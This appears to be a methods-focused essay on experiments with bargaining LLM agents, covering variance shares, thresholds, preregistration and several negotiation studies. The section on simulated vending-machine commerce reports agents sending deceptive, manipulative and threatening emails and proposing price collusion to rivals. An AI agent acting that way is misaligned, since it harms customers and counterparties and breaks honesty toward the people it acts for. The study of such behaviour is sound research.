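Researchers often want to know how much of the variation in outcomes comes from each of capability, group size and competition. *Shapley variance shares*, adapted from a method for dividing a coalition's gains, estimate this by adding the settings to the analysis in every possible order and averaging the extra variation each one explains.

Suppose capability alone explains 20% of the variation, group size alone explains 30%, and both together, including their interaction, explain 60%. Capability contributes 20% if it enters first and 30% if it enters second, so its share is the average, 25%. Group size contributes 30% if it enters first and 40% if it enters second, so its share is 35%. The method divides the 10% that comes from the interaction equally between them.

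The shares are easy to read because they are never negative and always add up to the total, but *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that they can't distinguish an interaction between settings from a correlation between them. If a researcher used mostly weak models in large groups, the shares would mix any interaction between capability and group size with the correlation created by that choice. A full sweep avoids this by running every combination equally often.

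Averaging can also hide a large effect in a single comparison. In *LLM Features Can Hurt GNNs* (2026), adding features from a language model to a classifier's original inputs cut its accuracy on one dataset by 17 percentage points. The harm looked much smaller in the Shapley values, which averaged this comparison with others, so the paper bases its claim on the direct comparison. Researchers should likewise report the important differences between cells alongside any variance shares.

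Each setting's share of the variation also depends on the range over which it is varied. Suppose 100 Arena points raise efficiency by 4 points, doubling the group lowers it by 5, each step in competition lowers it by 6, and there are no interactions. If the five models are evenly spaced over 400 Arena points, capability accounts for 43% of the variation that the three settings produce. If they span only 200 points, it accounts for 16%, even though the effect per Arena point is unchanged. The 90% that *When LLM Agents Negotiate* attributes to its delay setting likewise depends on how far apart its delay levels were. A claim such as "competition matters more than capability" is therefore true only for the ranges in the sweep, and the regression coefficients are usually more informative.

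### Thresholds and crossovers

A *crossover* is the point at which an effect changes sign, such as a capability level above which adding agents starts to hurt. In a straight-line fit, where the effect is *a* + *b* × capability, the crossover is at

−*a*/*b*

If *b* could plausibly be zero, this ratio could be almost anything. In Yang and Shi's main fit, using a team lowers the score by 19 points for a model with a capability index of 45% and by 36 points for one at 86%. Extending that line puts the crossover at about −1%, which no model can score. Yang and Shi had decided in advance to report a crossover only if the slope was clearly negative.

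Comparing a threshold with a simpler rule can show whether the threshold improves predictions. Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help or hurt in 10 of the 12 combinations where Yang and Shi could test it, but always choosing the single agent would have been right in all 12.

Chance can also create an apparent threshold, because a single agent that scores high by luck seems to gain less from a team. Yang and Shi prove that, with many models, the slope of the gain against the single agent's score approaches

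λ × true slope − (1 − λ)

where λ is the fraction of the variation in single-agent scores that comes from real differences between models. If λ is 0.8 and the true slope is zero, the results will still show a slope of −0.2. The separate capability measure that Yang and Shi used can't create a false slope, but it can make a real one look smaller.

### Many tests and one plan

If the researcher ran a separate test in each of the 60 cells and nothing had any effect, about three tests would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, there would be a 95% chance of at least one significant result.

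The Holm correction deals with this by ordering the *p*-values from smallest to largest and giving each its own threshold. With three tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05. Testing stops at the first *p*-value that misses its threshold, so *p*-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04 would give one significant result instead of three. Three of the 19 coefficients in Kim and colleagues' regression remained significant after this correction.

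Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power less when fewer tests are planned. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) compared groups of nine agents that all received the same number with groups of nine that each received a different number. It fixed its main comparisons in advance, two for each of four models, and predicted the direction of the effect only for the two models that had responded to such numbers before.

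*Preregistration* means publishing the predictions, the planned analysis and the rules for interpreting it before running the experiment. Qian (2026), for example, recorded every prediction and acceptable margin in a public repository before the runs for *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, a study that used Claude Opus 4.8 and cost only $138.76.

In the second of its two experiments, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One position paid a bonus for compliance, while rewards for misaligned behaviour peaked at another. A theory predicted that misalignment would change smoothly with the two payments, as long as the agents stayed spread out. Qian had set the minimum spread at 5.31, and none of the 72 runs exceeded 4.85, so the result under the rules had to be "cannot answer". Without those rules, an analyst might have fitted a curve anyway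 or declared the theory false.

The agents usually gathered at or near one of the two positions, and which one sometimes depended on chance. In one condition, seven of eight runs ended near the reward peak and one ended almost exactly at the compliance position. A sweep with one run per cell could have produced either result, and a straight-line regression would fit such a jump between positions poorly.

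Qian also reports a failed test, in which copies with the same information should have ended a betting market with equal wealth but did not. Another test was inconclusive because its rule for defining random noise used only conditions with enough spread, and no condition had enough. Qian amended the plan three times, each time before the affected runs. The third amendment followed a first attempt in which only 36% of the market answers were readable. Qian reran the faulty parts and kept the rest.

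A preregistered prediction can still be easy to meet. In the betting experiment, the difference between two agents' growth in wealth had to match the difference in how much information their stated beliefs contained, to within 0.05 units. The largest error was 0.0457. But Qian calculated both differences from the same stated beliefs, and they match automatically when an agent works out its probabilities correctly, so the test mostly showed that Claude could do this. The study also provides only weak evidence about capability, because it compares one frontier model with earlier results from a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

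The plan for the 60-cell sweep should specify the models, the capability scale, the main outcome and its scale, and the one or two coefficients that matter most. It should also include a rule for handling unreadable answers and a description of the results that would leave the question open.

### Checks for a false capability effect

- Enter one model twice under different labels. The gap between its two scores shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.
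- Shuffle the capability ratings among the models and refit the regression. Five models allow 120 orders, and the real one should give a steeper slope than nearly all the others.
- Leave out each model in turn, then each provider. An effect that depends on one of them is not a general effect of capability.
- Replace the capability ratings with release dates or average message length. If these predict the scores equally well, the sweep can't single out capability.
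- Count unreadable answers and timeouts separately, then score them in a different way. A lead that disappears came from formatting or speed.
- Repeat some cells with a second prompt and a second partner model. The lead may exist only in the original combination.
- Refit without the cells near 0% or 100%, and on a second scale. An interaction that disappears may come from the way the benchmark keeps score.

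## What sweeps have found about stronger agents

A stronger agent can create more value and still leave its partner worse off. Suppose two weak agents play the three-item game and halve every item, for 5 points each. A stronger agent then replaces one of them and gets A, B and a third of C, leaving the rest of C to its partner. The payoffs are now 9.33 and 4. Joint efficiency rises from 67% to 89%, but the partner loses a point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable model does not guarantee a *Pareto improvement*, a change that helps someone and hurts no one.

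### Three games and more than 30 models

One sweep covers over 5,000 games, more than 30 models and groups of up to ten agents. It measures capability by Arena rating and, separately, by reasoning budget. The agents divide items, bargain over a treaty, or decide together which projects to fund.

As capability rose, joint efficiency increased and stronger agents took more surplus from weaker ones. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models, so identifying the shift doesn't require extrapolating to future ones. The capability level at which it occurs depends on which outcome is used as the fairness reference. In the example above, the upgraded agent gets 24% more than it would under the Nash bargaining solution. If it could get 6 points elsewhere, the same deal would give it only 11% more.

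The type of game also matters. Outcomes in treaty bargaining were more stable across capability gaps than outcomes in the other two games. However, the Princeton thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* had found that treaty bargaining was one of the two games with the strongest signs of exploitation. Both findings could be true if stronger agents get more than a fair share of most treaties but gain little extra as the gap widens. The thesis also found that agents in the project-funding game struggled to coordinate when money was scarce, which presumably left less for a stronger agent to take.

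Zhang and colleagues found that more capability did not steadily improve results when competition was high. One possible reason is that strong agents bargain harder and reach agreement less often when there are few good trades. Comparing deal rates across capability levels would test this.

Larger reasoning budgets did not reliably help either, which makes it less likely that agents lose mainly because they can't calculate enough. It also raises the question of what Arena ratings measure. The essay *What is LMArena actually measuring* suggests that they may reward persuasiveness more than intelligence, though it also lists flaws in the method as a possible reason for the fast rise in frontier models' ratings. If the essay is right, Arena ratings could predict bargaining results because the same persuasive style wins both votes and concessions. But *The Automated but Risky Game* found that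 bargaining results also track MMLU scores closely, and persuasion does not help on a multiple-choice test. Refitting the sweep with test scores in place of Arena ratings would help show whether persuasiveness explains the results.

This design's main strength is its large number of models, because few other studies have enough to detect a moderate correlation. Using three games also makes the result less likely to reflect one set of rules. Release date and developer can still confound the result.

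There are also few games for each combination of conditions. If each game tested one model, 5,000 games would give about 55 per model in each type of game, split across every level of competition, group size and reasoning budget. Results for larger groups are therefore tentative, and the thesis describes its own experiments with more than two agents as preliminary. They suggest that a capability advantage can persist in groups and sometimes grow, through coalitions and *focal points* (options that stand out, so everyone expects the others to choose them).

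### A supply contract with a known best deal

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu, tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make, and the buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40. The quantity determines the total profit, and the payment determines how it is split, so creating value can be measured separately from taking it.

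In self-play, average efficiency rose from 91.0% for the lowest tier to 96.4% for the middle tier and 98.9% for the flagships. The table breaks this down by company, with all figures in percent.

| Company | Efficiency, lowest tier | Efficiency, flagship | Buyer's share, lowest tier | Buyer's share, middle tier | Buyer's share, flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 84.6 | 98.2 | 39.8 | 41.9 | 37.9 |
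| Google | 98.7 | 99.8 | 44.3 | 51.4 | 53.9 |
| Alibaba | 89.8 | 98.7 | 52.7 | 66.8 | 91.4 |

Google's flagship was only about one point more efficient than its lowest-tier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the overall rise in efficiency comes from the poor results of GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine models without built-in reasoning. GPT-4o mini accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 36.2% of negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two models are also the oldest in the study, and Liang and Xu acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of tier from the effects of reasoning and age.

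They also varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.2. More reasoning led to faster agreements but did not significantly change efficiency or the split. This is only weak evidence that reasoning doesn't matter, because GPT-5.2 was already close to 100% efficiency. Both sides also got the same increase in effort, so the test could not show whether extra reasoning gives one side an advantage.

In Liang and Xu's analysis, capability accounts for just under 5% of the variation in efficiency between individual deals. The four factors in the analysis together explain only 7% of that variation, and capability makes up 66% of the explained part. The analysis leaves out loss-making deals, which removes some of the weakest models' worst results, so capability's true share may be higher. A firm that makes thousands of deals would notice the difference between tiers, but knowing the tier does little to predict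 how efficient any one deal will be.

### Within one company and between companies

Self-play cannot show which model is better at winning surplus. Qwen3-Max buyers got 91% of the surplus against Qwen3-Max sellers, which could mean the model is a strong buyer or a weak seller. As a seller against the other two flagships, it kept only 27% of the surplus, so weak selling explains much of the self-play result.

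Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5 mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5 mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini sells | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 sells | 35.2% | 37.9% |

Upgrading from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.2 helped in all four comparisons, but the gain depended on the agent's role and opponent. Buyers gained 10 points against GPT-5 mini and 3 against GPT-5.2, while sellers gained 7 and 14. Two studies of the same models could therefore report gaps of 3 and 14 points. Mixed pairs were about as efficient as same-model pairs (96.8% and 96.1%, a difference that could be due to chance). GPT-5.2 took more from GPT-5 mini partly by holding out longer as a seller.

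The three flagships then played each other as both buyer and seller. Across the two roles, Gemini 3 Pro took an average of 57% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 49% and Qwen3-Max 44%. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider is a more reliable predictor of who gains than its capability. The models' written reasoning suggests that they have different styles. Gemini's first offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits, and Qwen tended to respond with prices based on its costs when selling.

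However, the design doesn't fully support this conclusion, which depends on the three flagships being equally capable. "Flagship" only means the top model in a company's own range. If Gemini 3 Pro was the most capable of the three, capability could explain its lead. A fair test would rate the capability of all nine models on one scale and then check whether the provider still predicts the split.

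The design rules out several other explanations. Every model played both roles, made the first offer in half the games and received the same instructions. When the researchers removed all mention of the cost of delay, negotiations lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, but efficiency did not change significantly and the three companies stayed in the same order. They did not test models from Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

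Yale has also compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations. The notice of this analysis, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), names neither the models nor the winner. If each model also played itself and the negotiations were spread evenly, each of the 15 pairings would have had 1,000 negotiations. That is enough to rank the five models precisely, but five are too few to show that capability explains the ranking.

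### When the larger model does no better

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* introduces AgoraBench, a benchmark in which language models buy goods such as cameras and drones in nine kinds of market, including monopolies and markets where buyers can pay in instalments. The buyer's score, which has a maximum of about 3, combines how much of the possible saving it got, how far it reduced the opening price, and how closely the goods matched the buyer's preferences. The researchers weighted these three parts to match the choices of people who compared pairs of negotiations.

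Larger models scored higher in the Gemini family but not in the GPT family. Averaged over all nine markets, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.38 and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 1.04, while GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo all scored about 1.25.

The researchers then compared a plain prompt with one that included instructions for the buyer to estimate the seller's cost and work out parts of its own score before making an offer. The first three models in the table faced a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller. The other two, OpenAI's open models with 120 and 20 billion parameters, faced a DeepSeek V3.2 seller.

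| Buyer | One product, plain prompt | Several products, plain prompt | One product, scoring prompt | Several products, scoring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.33 | 0.99 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

GPT-4o had the lowest score of the first three models with the plain prompt and the highest with the scoring prompt. It evidently had an ability that the plain prompt did not bring out. But the scoring prompt includes what the benchmark rewards, so GPT-4o may be better at maximising a stated formula without being better at bargaining in general.

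The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, clearly outscored the smaller one only with several products and the plain prompt, and it did so by reaching more deals (86% against 65%). Dividing each score by the deal rate gives 1.47 for the larger model and 1.51 for the smaller one, so the larger model's deals were no better. Turning on built-in reasoning raised GPT-5.1's scores by 0.15 with one product and 0.11 with several, but barely changed DeepSeek V3.2's. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning does not reliably improve bargaining.

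AgoraBench used the same seller for every buyer in a group, which removes differences between opponents. As a result, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the highest-scoring of the older models, bargained with a copy of itself. Because AgoraBench scores only the buyer, a higher score could come from creating value or from taking it from the seller.

Training for the task can matter more than general capability. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to bargain as a buyer. Against a GPT-5.4 seller it had not faced in training, the model earned a reward of 0.41. GPT-5.4 earned 0.18 as a buyer against the same seller, and the untrained Qwen model earned −0.27. General capability ratings would have placed the trained model well below GPT-5.4, so they can be badly wrong about how specialised agents will perform.

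### Twelve models in simulated commerce

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues most directly. The researchers analysed 2,583 emails between agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which usually four models run competing vending-machine businesses at one location for a year. Each model starts with $500 and can trade goods and money with its rivals. The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as *misaligned*, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a proposal to collude or a threat.

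One study ranked 12 models by the profit each made running the business alone, and found no sign that stronger models targeted weaker ones. The gap in rank between sender and recipient had almost no relationship with whether an email was misaligned (odds ratio 1.04, where 1 means no relationship). A model's rank also had almost no correlation with its overall rate of misaligned emails (−0.07).

With 12 models, the 95% interval around that correlation runs from about −0.62 to 0.52. When two other language models classified the emails, the intervals for the odds ratio were 0.40 to 1.60 and 0.58 to 2.52. The study did not find exploitation, but these intervals are too wide to rule it out.

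More importantly, it counts messages rather than money. An agent that gets a very good price from a weak rival through honest, stubborn bargaining sends no misaligned emails, and a misaligned email may not hurt its recipient. About a fifth of the misaligned emails were about collusion, which can benefit both agents at their customers' expense. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for standard items. Another 65% contained false claims, many of which may have been mistakes. Of the promises the researchers could check, agents kept 57% of those in misaligned emails and 32% of those in neutral ones. These results are compatible with stronger agents taking more of the surplus.

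The profit figures don't settle the question either. Average profit fell from $3,076 when models ran alone to $1,447 when they competed. The flagship models lost the most, and Li and colleagues say that competition costs the most capable models the most. But they use the same solo profits to measure both capability and loss. Models that earned little alone had little to lose, and a model that got lucky when running alone would look capable and also seem to lose a lot from competition.

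The design handles some other confounds well. The classifier's input did not show which models had written the emails, and the finding held when the analysis allowed for differences between model families. However, the agents chose whom to write to, and the number of emails per model ranged from 21 to 469. The strongest predictor of an agent sending a misaligned email was having recently received one from the same partner, which raised the odds by 65%. A model's conduct therefore depends partly on its rivals, and its rate of misaligned emails could change with a different mix of models.

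### People, language models and a purpose-built trader

Most of this evidence comes from pairs of agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a three-player trading game to compare 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a program written for the game. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value for every other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another values it at $0.90, the first can sell it to the second for a green chip and both gain. Players take turns proposing trades, three each, and the other two accept or decline. If both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade.

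The program tracks which private values are consistent with the other players' decisions so far, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Groups of these programs captured 74% to 80% of the largest possible surplus, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, the better language-model groups captured 62% and people 59%.

The program made selfish offers that other players often rejected, but its group still created the most value, so a high rejection rate doesn't indicate poor bargaining in this game. The language models made cautious offers that gave a lot away, and other copies usually accepted them.

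All the groups played the same starting positions, which removes differences in luck and difficulty. But every group contained only one type of player, so the experiment can't show which type would gain at another's expense. The language models' generous offers would probably hurt them against the program, which accepts good offers without making equally generous ones. Another limitation is that Qian and colleagues left out two newer models they tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, neither of which could reliably propose valid trades. Including them would have made newer models look like worse bargainers because of their invalid trades.

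### Stronger agents in markets with real goods

In Anthropic's Project Deal, a market with real goods, stronger agents got better prices. Agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the run whose deals people carried out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Claude Opus's advantage of $2.45 to $2.68 over Claude Haiku is roughly 12% of that run's average price of about $21.50.

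Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* found a much smaller gap in simulated retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have with equally capable ones. The studies used different models, but the goods may also explain part of the difference. Bargaining can move the price of a new phone only so far because its usual price is well known, whereas a colleague's old bike has no established price.

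Anthropic assigned the models at random, so differences between their owners are an unlikely explanation. However, the experiment compares only two models, both from one company. It also can't show how much value the trades created, because a price does not measure how much the buyer wanted the item.

In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Each participant ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well the agents represented them. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Because the people and books stayed the same, differences between them could not explain the results, as they could when comparing agents within a single market. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. All the agents were versions of Claude, so this doesn't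 show whether the same holds for models from different companies.

### How much of the disagreement the designs explain

| Study | Measure of strength | Opponents | What it scores | Do stronger agents create more? | Do they take more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Arena rating and reasoning budget | Stronger and weaker models | Efficiency and surplus taken | Yes | Yes |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Release tier | Copies and some mixed pairs | Profit of both sides | Yes, mainly above the weakest models | Yes within OpenAI, unclear between companies |
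| *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* | Model size and version | One fixed seller per group | Buyer's score | Not measured | Depends on the model family and prompt |
| Li and colleagues | Profit when alone | Mixed rivals | Misaligned emails | Not measured | Not measured |
| Anthropic, Project Deal | Release tier | Random mix of two models | Prices and deals | Unclear | Yes |

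The difference in scores is enough to explain why the vending study found no exploitation, since that study did not measure who gained from each trade. The other studies mostly found that a stronger agent can take more from a weaker one, but their results differ on how reliably this happens.

Opponents can change both the size of a model's advantage and its rank. The gain from the GPT-5.2 upgrade ranged from 3 to 14 points, depending on the opponent. In *E-Commerce Bench*, where 18 models buy from scripted suppliers, the best model kept 81% of the bargaining range and the worst kept 60%. The average across models varied by only 5 points between types of supplier, but a model's rank could move by up to thirteen places.

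The game also limits how much value a stronger agent can add. In the supply contract, the flagships already captured 98.9% of the possible total, and Zhang and colleagues' games may leave more room to improve. The "yes" in the second row of the table therefore depends on the weak models' performance as much as the strong models'.

Liang and Xu measure strength differently from Zhang and colleagues, which probably explains much of the remaining conflict between the two studies. Liang and Xu's tiers don't compare models across companies, as Zhang and colleagues' Arena ratings do. If Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max have different ratings, part of what Liang and Xu call a provider effect would count as a capability effect in the other study. A regression on both provider and rating could separate the two effects, but it would need several models from each company at overlapping ratings.

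GPT-4o's failure to beat GPT-4o mini is harder to dismiss, because both faced the same seller under the same rules and scoring. But the prompt changed the result, so the evidence supports a claim about a model together with its instructions. The same applies to *Advancing AI Negotiations*, which compared instructions across 180,000 negotiations and so cannot show what a stronger model adds. In Yadav, Black and Sourbut's information-sharing game, o3 completed fewer tasks than the less capable o3-mini because its agents withheld information. A model's tendencies can therefore outweigh its ability even when the instructions are the same.

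### From simulated deals to real ones

Simulations are more useful for learning how a stronger agent gains than for predicting how much money it will gain. The result in Project Deal is in the same direction as the results of the simulated sales, but the percentages differ by a factor of about six.

Simulations may exaggerate how much value bargaining skill adds, because simulated agents usually receive an exact list of what their owner wants. In Project Swap, agents had to learn this from a five-minute chat. They agreed with their owner on which of two books ranked higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the participants. Better bargaining cannot fix that unless the agents also ask better questions.

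Companies also put checks on their agents that benchmarks leave out. Liang and Xu excluded approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off so that they could observe the models' own behaviour. A simple program could reject any contract that loses money, which would remove the most dangerous weakness of the cheapest models but would not make them as good as the others at creating value. Across all nine models, outcomes fell 4.56 percentage points short of full efficiency. Poor terms in otherwise acceptable contracts accounted for 2.89 of those points, failed negotiations for 1.11 and loss-making contracts for only 0.56.

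Liang and Xu told both agents how costly delay was for the other side, which real negotiators rarely know. Owners can also choose what to tell their own agent about delay. For five of the nine models, buyers earned more on average when their instructions made them less patient than their owners were. GPT-4o mini's buyers earned an extra 278 units of profit. The researchers picked the best setting after seeing the results, so a new user should expect a smaller gain. But the owner of a weak agent may be able to reduce its disadvantage by changing one number in the prompt, and a sweep that keeps that number fixed would not show this.
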